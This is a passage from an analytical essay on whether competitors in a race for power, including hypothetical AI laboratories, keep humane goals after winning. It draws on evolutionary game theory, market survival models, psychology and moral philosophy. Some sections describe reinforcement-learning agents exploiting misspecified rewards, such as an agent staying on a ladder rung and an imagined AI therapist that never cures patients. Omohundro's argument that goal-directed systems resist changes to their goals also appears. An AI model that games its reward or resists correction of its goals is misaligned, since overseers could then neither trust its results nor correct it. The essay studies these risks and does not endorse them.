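*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) allows every possible goal, whereas the duopoly model allowed only one kind of departure from profit-seeking. Members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a game. Each player sees its opponent's goal with probability p, and otherwise knows only how common each goal is. The population is stable if a few newcomers with different goals can neither outperform the existing members nor change behaviour much.

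They proved that if goals are fully visible, only efficient outcomes can be stable. In a symmetric game, an outcome is efficient if the two players could not both do better by switching together to another strategy. If goals are completely hidden, only Nash equilibria of the material game can be stable. These are outcomes in which neither player could gain more success by changing its action alone. Stable outcomes that involve no randomising must still be efficient when goals are almost fully visible, and must still be Nash equilibria when goals are almost fully hidden.

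A hypothetical race between two laboratories illustrates both results. Each laboratory decides whether to run full safety tests. Each earns 3 if both test and 1 if both skip. If only one skips, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Skipping earns more than testing whatever the other laboratory does, so mutual skipping is the only Nash equilibrium, although mutual testing is the efficient outcome.

If goals are fully visible, a few laboratories that want to test with their own kind and skip testing with everyone else can spread in a population where everyone skips. They earn 1 against the existing laboratories, the same as everyone else does, but 3 with each other. Game theorists call this a secret handshake, after a 1990 paper by Arthur Robson.

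The handshake still works when recognition is rare. If the newcomers test only when they recognise one of their own, then in a meeting between two of them both test with probability p², only one tests with probability 2p(1 − p), and both skip otherwise. Their average payoff is

3p² + 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p,

which is more than 1 for any p above zero. Universal skipping is therefore unstable as soon as goals are even slightly visible.

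Universal testing can also fail. Suppose everyone tests unless they recognise a skipper. A skipper earns 1 if it is recognised, which happens with probability p, and 4 if it is not. Its average payoff is 4 − 3p, which is higher than the testers' 3 whenever p is below a third. Below that level, neither universal testing nor universal skipping can last.

These figures assume that players who see a goal never misread it. Pardo (2017), in *A Note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, replaces rare but perfect information with signals that may be wrong. If the signals are almost uninformative, then however often players receive them, outcomes like mutual skipping become stable again. False alarms can have this effect in the safety example. If one laboratory in a thousand is a newcomer, and newcomers mistake ordinary laboratories for their own kind 1% of the time, those mistakes lower their average payoff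 by about 0.01 per meeting, while recognising each other raises it by at most 0.002.

The efficiency result does not apply to the duopoly, where visible goals made both firms poorer, because the duopoly had no goals that could produce a handshake. If a few firms in a population with α = 1/5 wanted to produce 0.25 with each other and 0.4 with everyone else, they would earn 0.125 together and 0.08 otherwise, and so would spread. Conclusions about which goals win can therefore depend on which goals the modeller included, which was one of the economist Larry Samuelson's criticisms of the whole approach.

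Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, study players who always occupy different roles, such as employers and employees. Under full visibility, a stable outcome must be Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A Pareto-efficient outcome can still give one side nearly everything. With three or more roles, stability is harder to achieve because newcomers in several roles can arrive together and make up each other's losses.

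None of these results identifies a single goal that survives. Tu and Juang point out that any existing type has others that behave the same way and succeed equally, so their theorems are about which outcomes last. When goals are hidden, the humane Alder and the ruthless Birch are equally fit as long as they act alike. Galeazzi and Franke (2015), in *Smart Transformations*, quote Robson and Samuelson's view that studying the evolution of unobservable preferences "leads to no new results", since studying conduct directly gives the same answer. That is true of conduct during the race, but not of what the winner does afterwards.

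### Mimics and the price of deception

If visible decency brings an advantage, others have a reason to fake it. Robson and Samuelson object that economists cannot simply assume that faces and voices reveal feelings, because those signals evolve too and people often mislead each other. Heller and Mohlin respond with a model in which the ability to deceive evolves alongside goals.

Each player has a goal and a level of cleverness, and higher levels carry a larger penalty. When two players differ in cleverness, the cleverer one may deceive the other. If it does, it sees the other's goal perfectly and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. If the deception fails, or the players are equally clever, each sees the other's goal.

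Heller and Mohlin prove that in almost all games only efficient outcomes can be stable, even if deception takes little effort and always works against the less clever. This is again because of the handshake, since the cleverest players can recognise each other. If they play inefficiently with each other, equally clever newcomers can do better by copying their behaviour towards everyone else and cooperating among themselves.

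In games where players can punish each other, as they can by skipping tests, the efficient outcome is stable only if the most a player could gain by departing from it alone is smaller than the effective cost of deception. In the safety game, that gain is 1, the difference between 4 and 3. Each level of cleverness has an extra cost and a probability of deceiving the least clever players, and the effective cost of deception is the smallest ratio of that cost to that probability at any level.

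Suppose that becoming clever enough to deceive naive testers half the time costs 0.3. The effective cost is 0.6, which is less than 1, so deceivers invade. They gain 1 half the time and always bear the cost of 0.3, for an average net gain of 0.2. The population then has no stable state, since mutual testing was the only candidate. If the cost is instead 0.6, the effective cost is 1.2 and deceivers lose 0.1 on average. An inspection regime could therefore protect humane conduct by making deception more costly or less likely to succeed, even if deception remains possible.

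The efficiency result depends heavily on the assumption that equally clever players can see each other's goals. That may not hold for two equally clever laboratories trying to conceal their plans from each other. The result also matters little when rivals compete for a fixed prize, because every outcome has the same total payoff and is therefore equally efficient. Heller and Mohlin analyse rock-paper-scissors, a game of this kind, and find a population in which clever and naive players coexist. The clever players beat the naive ones, but maintaining their cleverness uses up what they win.

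### Decency that others can detect

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience can benefit its owner materially if others can detect it. People with a conscience can commit to behaviour that a purely self-interested person would abandon once it stopped benefiting them, and this makes them attractive partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes Frank's model as one in which partners deal with each other only once. Good conduct can't bring benefits in future dealings, so the advantage goes to people who value it for its own sake.

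The safety game shows how reliably laboratories must detect decency for selection to favour it. Suppose decent laboratories always test, ruthless ones always skip testing, and laboratories choose partners using imperfect signs of decency. Let a be the chance that a decent laboratory gets a decent partner, and b the chance that a ruthless one does. A decent laboratory earns 3a on average, and a ruthless one earns 4b + (1 − b), or 1 + 3b. Decent laboratories therefore do better if a − b is more than a third. In a population that is three-quarters decent, for example, a could be 0.9 and b could be 0.3, which gives 2.7 for the decent and 1.9 for the ruthless. If partners meet at random, a and b are equal and the ruthless always do better. Ruthless laboratories that mimic the signs of decency raise b, which reduces the advantage of real decency even when it doesn't eliminate it.

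Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) derive the goal that does best when such sorting is fixed and goals are hidden. It combines self-interest with a Kantian concern, under which an agent judges an action by what would happen if the other player chose it too. The best weight on the Kantian concern equals the degree of sorting, a − b. In the safety game, an agent with this goal tests exactly when that weight is above a third, the same threshold as before.

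In Wang and Wu's model, players sort themselves into pairs, and no pair stays together if two players could do better by leaving their partners for each other. When players can see each other's goals, purely selfish players can lose because they get stuck in outcomes that are bad for both. Players who care only about the pair's total can also lose, because a selfish partner can take nearly all of it. Two kinds of goal avoid both problems. Players with the first kind maximise the pair's total and consider their own share only when choosing among outcomes that do so. Players with the second kind, which Wang and Wu call parochial, get satisfaction only from dealing with their own kind, and in those pairs they maximise the total. For every average of selfishness and concern for the total, there is some game in which players with that goal fall behind.

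When goals are hidden, only the parochial kind reliably keeps its advantage. A player of the first kind may be afraid to leave a bad partner, because the next one might be an impostor who exploits it. A parochial player has less to fear from impostors, since it gets nothing from dealing with outsiders, so it keeps looking for its own kind until the population has sorted itself. This gives some support to Carlsmith's suspicion that competition might preserve cooperation but not kindness to outsiders, since parochial players treat each other very well and place no value on anyone else. The result assumes that players can leave their partners freely, which rivals in a race often can't do.

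### Selection by markets

In the models so far, success depends on how particular opponents behave. But traders in a large market mostly respond to prices, so nobody adjusts to what any one trader wants. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) ask which traders keep their wealth in the long run and which lose nearly all of it.

Their clearest result is for complete markets, where traders can buy a contract that pays out in any possible future event. Each trader has beliefs about what will happen, a payoff function that describes how much it enjoys different amounts of consumption, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that measures patience. The payoff function also determines the trader's taste for risk. In *The Market Organism* (2006), where events are independent draws from fixed probabilities, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

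s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/r)

p is the true probability of an event, r is the probability the trader assigns to it, and the sum covers all possible events. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest vanishes, meaning its consumption shrinks towards zero.

Greater patience (a higher β) can make up for inaccurate beliefs. Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin. The first has correct beliefs and β = 0.95, so its index is −0.051. The second thinks heads has a 60% chance, which lowers its index by 0.020. If the second trader's β is 0.96, its index is −0.061 and it vanishes. If its β is 0.98, its index is −0.041 and the first trader vanishes instead.

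Taste for risk doesn't appear in the index because, in a complete market, the long-run trend in the ratio of two traders' values for a little extra consumption depends only on their patience and beliefs. If one trader's value grows without limit relative to the other's, that trader's consumption must be shrinking to nothing, whatever the shape of its payoff function. The proof assumes that extra consumption is worth less the more a trader has, and that its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. It also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds or grow slowly. Blume and Easley warn that the result may fail if growth is too fast, which matters for races over technologies that people expect to transform the economy.

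Markets of this kind select for patience, which is part of a trader's final goals because it reflects how much the trader cares about the future, but they don't select for what the wealth is used for. A patient philanthropist and a patient would-be dictator with equally good beliefs survive equally well, so long as the philanthropist waits to give money away, since giving it away now counts as consumption. With the payoff function Blume and Easley use in their leading example, each trader consumes a fraction 1 − β of its wealth in every period. If a trader who consumes 5% and one who consumes 4% start with equal wealth and have the same beliefs, the 5% trader's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 26% after a hundred periods. Christiano treats spending on a good life as a one-time loss, but the loss from a permanently higher rate of spending compounds.

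Blume and Easley show that payoff functions can affect survival when markets are incomplete, meaning that some risks have no contract to cover them. Taste for risk may therefore matter after all. One possible reason is that a trader who can't insure against a bad year may save more to prepare for it. How much more depends on how strongly it dislikes risk, and the extra saving has the same effect as patience.

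Bad beliefs can also survive. Coury and Sciubba (2006), in *Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets*, find that a range of beliefs can persist whatever the traders' discount factors. *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices* attributes such survival to the missing contracts, since better-informed traders have no way to exploit the others' mistakes. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) find that restrictions on trading need not make anyone vanish. Traders who can each use only some of the available contracts all survive if they are equally patient and have correct beliefs, and if the more restricted traders' options are coarser versions of the others'.

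Races for power resemble incomplete markets more than complete ones. No one sells a government a contract that pays out if it loses an arms race, and a losing government might be unable to collect. Boldness and caution could therefore affect who wins such a race even if they wouldn't affect who stays rich in a complete market.

### From the models to an actual race

These theorems mostly describe where a population ends up after many rounds, but a race may have only a few important rounds, and the pace of change can reverse the result. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) simulates players who learn how to play against each other. A selfish learner tries small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. A fair learner tries to raise the total payoff when the two players' payoffs are close, and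 to narrow the gap when they are not.

In a game where helping lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, only about 6% of runs with two selfish learners ended in mutual help. When a fair learner replaced one of them, most runs ended in mutual help. The fair learner starts by helping at a loss to itself, then makes its help conditional until helping in return becomes the selfish learner's best option. This works even if neither learner can see the other's goal.

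McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete. Fair learners regularly invaded selfish populations when players switched rules much more slowly than they adjusted strategies, but selfish learning won when rules and strategies changed at a similar pace. This is probably because a fair learner gives up payoff before its partner has learnt to respond, and a short contest ends before it can recover the loss.

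The models also tend to repeat one game indefinitely, whereas a real race may begin as a contest for customers and end as a struggle over regulation or military power. Galeazzi and Franke had several types of player compete across a large number of randomly generated games. One type wanted the highest payoff, another the highest total, and another the largest lead over its opponent. A fourth wanted to minimise regret, the gap between its payoff and what it would have received from its best reply. When players had no idea what their opponents would do and guarded against the worst case, the regret type did best. In a population of regret-minimisers, its average payoff was 6.63, against 6.46 for the type that wanted the highest payoff. The type that wanted the largest lead did worst, at 5.94, which suggests that a desire to beat opponents may be a handicap across many contests even if it helps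 in one.

In the models of goal evolution and market survival, each agent keeps the same goals for life. In terms of the Price equation, those models cover filtering and leave out reshaping, except when a new goal appears at random. They also leave out the possibility that agents with limited foresight do better if they want a useful means for its own sake. If a firm enters the market wanting only profit and comes to value output after ten years of fighting for market share, these models can represent it only as a newcomer with a different goal, without explaining how the goal changed.

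## How means become ends within one agent

A firm that entered the market for profit and now values output for its own sake has turned a means into an end. John Stuart Mill thought people often do this. In *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he says money is worth only what it will buy, and is otherwise no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles. Yet many people want to have money more than they want to spend it, and their desire for it can keep growing while their desire for the things it buys fades. Mill says much the same of power and fame, and explains these desires by association. Money, power and fame help people get so many other things that people come to want them for their own sake.

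Money can be worth having only as a means and still be part of what people want for its own sake, because the first claim can be about value and the second about psychology. Only the psychological claim matters for racing. If it is true, someone could seek power in order to do good and later want it even when it does no good. Mill supports this claim with everyday observations, but they can be interpreted in other ways. For example, a miser who fears poverty still wants money as a means to security.

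### Motives that outlive their purpose

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport turned Mill's observation into a general theory. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, as a tree stops depending on its seed. In his examples, a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea, and a businessman who has long been financially secure works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on with his plans. Allport thought the process could also make people kinder. A mother who at first looks after her child only for fear of the neighbours may come to love it, and keep caring for it even when they criticise her for it.

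Allport also collected experiments that show carry-over, in which conduct outlasts its original reason. Rats that had learned a long route to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a shorter one. Factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended. In another study, an experimenter irritated rats' ears with a sticky liquid. A month after the study began, the rats still cleaned their ears more than untreated rats did, although no irritation was visible under a microscope. Allport noted that this study did not establish whether the habit was permanent. None of these experiments shows that the rats or the workers had come to want anything new.

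Allport expected objections from two sides. Behaviourists, who explained conduct by learned responses to stimuli, could say that leftover cues kept the old behaviour going. An angler who has always fished on warm June days, for example, might want to fish whenever the weather is that warm. Allport replied that this explanation relies too much on people happening to meet the right cues, because people with a strong interest look for opportunities to pursue it and overcome obstacles.

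The other objection came from the psychologist William McDougall, who held that all motives draw their energy from a few instincts. He argued that if practice turned means into motives, perfected skills would become the strongest motives. Adults have practised walking and dressing for decades, but they mostly walk to get somewhere and dress to go out. Allport accepted much of this. He concluded that people are driven only by unfinished skills and habits still being formed, and that a motive subsides once its goal is reached. A learner is eager to drive, whereas an experienced driver uses the car to get somewhere. Lasting interests such as science, art and love keep their force because nobody completes them.

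On this revised theory, a race can change a racer's goals, but the change may not outlast victory. A director who has come to want to beat one particular rival should lose interest after beating it. A director who has come to love competing, or to want to be ahead of everyone, has no such stopping point, much like the people in Keynes's forecast whose needs are relative to their neighbours'.

Allport's everyday cases are also open to other explanations. Because the businessman no longer needs the money, Allport infers that he now values his plans for their own sake. But the businessman may instead want the respect of his peers, or may not know what else to do with his days.

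### Four reasons why a winner might not stop

Suppose the laboratory Alder has won its race, and its director, who wants to cure diseases, knows that no rival can catch up. The director promised to restore the six-month safety review, but a year later the review still takes six weeks. The director may have acquired a habit, a new belief, a need for self-justification or a new terminal goal.

If the short review is a habit, the director has not reconsidered the schedule. If it rests on a new belief, the director still wants to cure people safely but has concluded from experience that six weeks is enough. Self-justification also involves a belief, but one that protects the director's self-image. Restoring the longer review would mean admitting that the short one put people at risk, so the director finds reasons to think it did not. If the director has a new terminal goal, they want to stay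 ahead for its own sake and keep the short review because it helps.

| What changed | If good evidence shows that short reviews are dangerous | If the director can restore the long review without admitting a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Restores it, perhaps with lapses | Restores it once someone raises the matter |
| Belief | Restores it | Keeps the short one until the evidence changes |
| Self-justification | Disputes the evidence | Restores it |
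| Terminal goal | Keeps the short one unless the danger threatens Alder's lead | Keeps the short one |

A more direct test of the director's goals would be an offer from Birch to release a cure a year before Alder could. A director who still wants above all to cure people should welcome the offer, whatever has happened to the safety review, while one who now wants to be ahead would try to block it. The test works only if the director believes the offer, since someone who distrusts Birch might refuse it for humane reasons.

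The four explanations can also apply in sequence. A director might cut the review reluctantly, decide afterwards that the cut was harmless, and eventually take pride in running the world's fastest laboratory. Experiments on whether small acts of dishonesty lead to larger ones test the early part of this sequence. A new director with Alder's original goals would probably end a habit or a self-justification quickly, because they would have no past decisions to defend, but they might pick up the mistaken belief from the laboratory's files.

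### Why limited agents may need means as ends

An agent can also value a means for its own sake from the start, because evolution or a designer made it that way. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, and *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that valuing food and sex for their own sake usually helps animals do this when they understand the world imperfectly. If they understood it perfectly, they would do best by wanting only descendants and treating food and sex as ways to get them.

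In the model, an agent has one chance to accept or reject an option, such as some food that is risky to reach. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It doesn't know p or q, but it gets a signal about each and uses a single rule to turn both signals into estimates. Reproducing is worth 1 to the agent, and accepting is worth an extra y for its own sake. If δ is its estimate of p − q, it accepts whenever y + δ is above zero.

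The best y depends on the situations in which the agent judges the two choices to be equally good. If the choices really are equally good on average in those situations, the best y is zero, because any liking for the act would only distort the agent's decisions. If accepting is better on average, a positive y corrects the error. The agent's average error over all situations is irrelevant, because a small change in y affects only choices that were nearly tied.

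In one example, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. Rejecting always gives a one-third chance of success (q = 1/3), but the agent's signal about q is pure noise, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that wants only to reproduce succeeds 50% of the time. Adding the taste at its best strength, y = 1/3, raises this to about 52.5%. An agent without the taste that knew q would succeed about 55.6% of the time, so the taste partly makes up for not knowing q.

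It only needs to make up for what the agent fails to understand. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate taste for courtship. The best y can be very large when an act is usually right and the agent's information is poor, which may be why people can't stop blinking for more than a few seconds, even with good reason. By the same logic, a founder who understands exactly how market share will pay for medical research has little need to love market share. Leaving aside the advantage that a visible commitment can bring, competition should therefore favour a love of winning most strongly among racers who understand the race badly.

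Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found a similar effect in simulated agents that used reinforcement learning. Such an agent receives a numerical reward after each step and gradually learns which actions lead to more reward. Singh and colleagues judged each agent's life by a separate score, called fitness, and searched for the rewards that led to the highest fitness.

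One set of agents lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained one point of fitness for each step it was not hungry. Food satisfied it for only one step, and water added nothing to its fitness. But a thirsty agent could not eat, and after each drink it had a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. The locations of the food and water varied between lives, so each agent had to learn them.

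Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave a hungry agent a reward of −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. It therefore penalised thirst by 0.04, even though thirst was bad only because it prevented eating. Every reward function that outperformed the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot, because agents that were too averse to thirst spent so much time avoiding it that they ate too little.

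An agent with unlimited time should eventually learn to drink without this help, because the learning method finds the best policy in the long run. So the benefit probably comes from the agents' limited experience, though Singh and colleagues did not test an agent with unlimited time. Their search also selected among ready-made rewards, which is closer to filtering than to reshaping. No agent began by valuing only food and later came to value water for its own sake.

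The simulations still suggest that if thirst no longer prevented eating, an agent rewarded only for food would gradually stop drinking, while one penalised for thirst would continue. For the first agent, drinking would no longer be a means to food.

A second experiment came close to testing this in reverse. Singh and colleagues put two boxes on the grid and tried reward functions based on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function made opening boxes attractive in itself, so agents opened them throughout the empty period and could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best reward based on fitness alone only started learning to open boxes then. The same preference would presumably keep the first group opening boxes if the food later disappeared for good.

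### When a slight confusion leads to complete failure

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which an agent that slightly overvalues a useful means never goes on to pursue the end. A designer who rewards the means might expect such a small error to do little harm, assuming the agent will still usually pursue the end.

An agent moves between three states. It receives 0 for each step in the common state, −1 in the instrumental state and M in the terminal state, where M is large. At each step in the first two states it can stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the instrumental state. From there it can move directly to the terminal state, which always sends it back to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

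With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state before starting again. It gains 99 every 102 steps, an average of about 0.97 per step. The worst an agent can do is reach the instrumental state and stay there, for an average of −1 per step.

Now suppose the designer confuses the reward in a state with the value of being there, meaning how much better the agent's prospects are from that state. The instrumental state has a reward of −1 but a very high value, because it is one step from a reward of 100. The table below sets the value of the common state to zero. Its last column shows the reward the agent is trained on if the designer makes a slight error, mixing 97% true reward with 3% value.

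| State | True reward | Long-run value | Reward with 3% confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
| Terminal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

The terminal state still has by far the highest reward. But an agent that goes there has to return to the common state and wait, so under the mistaken reward the full cycle brings in 101.91 every 102 steps, or about 1 per step. Staying in the instrumental state brings in 1.94 per step. The agent therefore stays there permanently and gets the worst possible result by the designer's real standard.

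Such a small error is enough because the reward for staying only has to exceed the average for the whole cycle, not 100. That average is about 1 because most of the cycle is waiting. With these numbers, the agent gets stuck once the share of value in the mixture passes about 2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, the same failure occurs if M is large enough and ε small enough.

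They also show how the confusion can arise when an AI system learns a reward function from people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike sweet food, or may want to be healthy. A common method of reward learning shows people two short stretches of behaviour and assumes they prefer the one with more reward. But people also care about where each stretch leads. If they compare single steps from the same starting point with this in mind, then with unlimited data the method learns value entirely in place of reward.

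An agent trained on a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge behaved much like the one in the example. It had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned reward gave credit for progress. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that treats compulsive hand-washing. It earns credit whenever a patient resists the urge for a minute, and can't earn more once the patient recovers. Training it to maximise this credit might lead it to assign one-minute exercises endlessly without curing the patient.

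In all these cases the agent is trained on the wrong reward from the beginning. So the example shows how much damage a slight change in what an agent wants could do, but not that pursuing a means causes such a change. Suppose the undesirable middle state is racing and the terminal state is using the winnings humanely. If the humane reward was rare and brief while being ahead was satisfying every day, a racer that had come to place even a little value on being ahead might never stop.

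The result depends on the winner being unable to stay in the terminal state. If the agent could stay there and collect 99.97 on every step, a slight taste for racing would not stop it from entering. A director who wants to enjoy a secure and friendly world for centuries is therefore in much less danger from slightly confusing means with ends than one who wants a single achievement that is followed by another long contest.

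### Reluctance and dirty hands

So far the danger has been that a racer comes to value the wrong thing. The philosopher Bernard Williams was concerned instead with the character of people whose work sometimes requires them to act badly. In *Politics and Moral Character* (1978), he accepts that politicians will sometimes have to lie or break promises for good ends, and that someone who always refuses probably can't achieve much in politics. But he argues that only people who are reluctant to do such things when necessary have much chance of not doing them when unnecessary.

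The argument depends on the limits of human judgement. Someone with perfect judgement could lie without hesitation when lying was justified and stop as soon as it was not. Real politicians decide quickly, with incomplete information and a personal stake in the answer. Reluctance to lie makes them look for alternatives and notice when lying is no longer justified. A politician who has lost that reluctance may still sincerely want good government but will think lying is necessary far more often than it is.

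This is a serious problem for the race-then-stop plan, because reluctance is a disadvantage during the race. Alder's director may hesitate for a week before deceiving a regulator, while Birch's director does it the same afternoon. Competition could therefore remove the reluctant directors, or lead them to hesitate less, without changing anyone's terminal goals. The winner would still want to cure diseases but would have lost the reluctance most likely to make it stop. A racer could keep its reluctance by moving a little more slowly than its rivals, if it can do so without losing.

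Michael Walzer, in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), argues that a justified wrong can still be a wrong. He imagines a decent candidate who can win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a corrupt local boss. Walzer thinks supporters may want the candidate to make the deal, and may want him in particular to make it because he has scruples about it. In a harder case, a leader who believes torture is always wrong orders it to find bombs hidden around a city. Walzer holds that the leader may have done what the situation required but should still feel guilty.

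People who feel this kind of guilt still treat the rule as binding. If Alder's director regards the short review as a wrong that Alder owes it to people to put right, the director has a reason to restore the long one as soon as possible. A director who thought the short review was simply the best policy under the circumstances would see no such obligation. But guilt is unpleasant, and people can relieve it by deciding that they did nothing wrong, which is the self-justification described above. Walzer also saw that private guilt is a weak safeguard. He wished there were a way to punish politicians for what they had done, but he could not name an authority that could do it.

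A utilitarian might reply that reluctance and guilt are useful only because people are bad at calculating, and that a more capable agent could do without them. Williams would disagree that they are merely useful, since he thought the people wronged by a justified act still had a legitimate complaint. But their usefulness is the main issue for the race-then-stop plan, and an agent without them would need some other way to notice when ruthless behaviour was no longer necessary.

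### Sincere revolutionaries

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, offers a different explanation of why winners don't stop. In *Why Does Power Corrupt?* (2007), he asks why so many revolutionaries end up resembling the rulers they overthrew. He suggests that, among our ancestors, people who sincerely believed they would rule better were more convincing than liars, and that those who then used their power to benefit themselves and their relatives left more descendants. Natural selection could thus have favoured both tendencies in the same person, even if that person was unaware of the second.

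On this account, the revolutionary had a taste for the benefits of power from the start, but it had no effect until power was available. The revolutionary therefore has not lied to anyone, and racing has not turned a means into an end. Samuelson and Swinkels give a milder example, in which people find cashews easy to leave in the cupboard but hard to resist on the table. They argue that selection can favour desires that strengthen when an option is within reach, because people's information may be less reliable about some kinds of choice than others. A calm decision made before the race could then be a poor guide to what the winner will want once power is within reach.

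Yudkowsky's account leads to different predictions from Mill's or Allport's. If repeated pursuit changes goals, as Mill and Allport suggest, long races should corrupt people more than short ones, and losers should change as well as winners. If power activates an existing tendency, as Yudkowsky suggests, people should change soon after they gain it, even if they raced for only a month or inherited it, while losers keep their ideals. Yudkowsky doesn't test these predictions, and a plausible story about ancestral life is weak evidence that the adaptation exists. Revolutionaries could also become harsh because they face real enemies, or harsh revolutionaries could be more likely to win.

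If he is right, a racer's sincerity is no evidence that they will stop. In a later essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he concludes that people should keep to certain rules even when breaking them seems to do more good, because such an adaptation would make a power grab feel justified. He also thinks an artificial mind need not have the same flaw. It would not have inherited human instincts about power, though a different process could give it other problems.

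### What a reflective agent would have to notice

The main reply to these worries is that an agent that understands the danger has a reason to prevent it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that most goal-directed systems will try to keep their goals unchanged. He imagines a book-loving agent whose goals an arsonist alters so that it enjoys burning books. The altered agent would destroy the books the present one wants to protect, so the present one should resist the change. Likewise, a humane racer should see that coming to love power would be bad for the people it wants to help, and should take precautions.

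Omohundro allows some exceptions. For example, an agent might gain from changing its goals and showing a rival the change, such as by coming to value revenge so that its threats are credible. The firm with a visible taste for output had the same advantage. In such cases, the agent's original goals are themselves a reason to abandon them. Even outside these exceptions, an agent with a reason to protect a goal may be unable to do so. A person may have excellent reasons to avoid a gambling addiction and still become addicted.

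To protect its goals, an agent must first be able to tell whether it wants something as a means or as an end. It could ask whether it would still want to be ahead if being ahead no longer helped anyone, but this is hard to answer honestly during a race, when being ahead always seems to help. The agent could learn more from small trials, such as giving up secrecy on one finished project and observing whether it looks for reasons to keep the project secret. A trial is informative only if the agent doesn't treat it as a performance for rivals or staff.

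The agent also needs to compare its present goals with its original ones. Suppose the weight Alder's director gives to patients, relative to staying ahead, falls by 4% a year, and an annual check raises an alarm if it has fallen by more than 5% since the previous check. The alarm never sounds, but after twenty years the weight is 44% of what it was. A check against the original level would raise the alarm in the second year, when the total fall reaches 7.8%. People might keep a written list of the conditions under which they promised to stop. But a director whose goals have changed can still reinterpret the word "secure" in that list, so someone who didn't take part in the race may have to judge whether the conditions have been met.

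The agent must also predict how it will change. Robson and Samuelson (2011) describe projection bias, the tendency to underestimate how much one's preferences will change. A director with this bias would take too few precautions at the start, while the original goals are still strong enough to motivate them. If Yudkowsky is right, watching for changes during the race would not be enough, because nothing would change until the race was won. The director would need to limit the winner's power in advance and make those limits hard for the winner to remove.

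An agent that protects its goals protects whichever goals it has at the time. An agent built with an aversion to thirst would defend that aversion along with its desire for food, even if its designer added the aversion only to help it eat. Similarly, a racer that notices too late that it loves winning may understand exactly how the race changed it and still not want to change back.

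## Laboratory experiments on people in competition

Experiments can separate reshaping, where competition changes people, from filtering, where it changes which people are competing. If researchers choose the competitors by lot, the competitors start with the same mix of goals as everyone else. If nearly all of them also stay to the end, any difference in behaviour between the two groups must come from competing or from chance. Whether the experiment can show a difference in goals, rather than only in conduct, depends on what the researchers measure and when.

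The strongest evidence comes from an online experiment with 18,123 people. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, each comparing a group that competed with one that did not. They randomly picked 50 of the 95 submitted designs, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. They then randomly assigned about 400 participants to each design and reported every result. Twenty-three designs measured cheating or deception, nine measured donations to charity, nine measured generosity to other participants, and four measured something else.

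On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147). This is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor behaves worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Results varied between designs by much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Taken alone, four of the 45 designs gave strong evidence of harm and one gave strong evidence of improvement. A researcher who had run only one design could therefore have found harm, improvement or no strong evidence of either, which is a reason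 for caution about single-design experiments on the subject.

The average effect also depends somewhat on which designs are included. The half that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect when analysed separately. In four designs, competitors and non-competitors dropped out at noticeably different rates, and the average effect in the other 41 was only about 0.065. People who leave a competition may differ morally from those who stay, so uneven dropout could create a difference between the groups even if competing didn't change anyone.

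### Misconduct that helps to win and misconduct that doesn't

In 26 of the designs, behaving badly improved a competitor's chance of winning. One design gave participants five minutes to solve puzzles and paid them 10p for each solution they claimed. Competitors got another 70p if they claimed more solutions than a randomly chosen opponent. The bonus makes lying more profitable, so any extra lying could be only a racing strategy.

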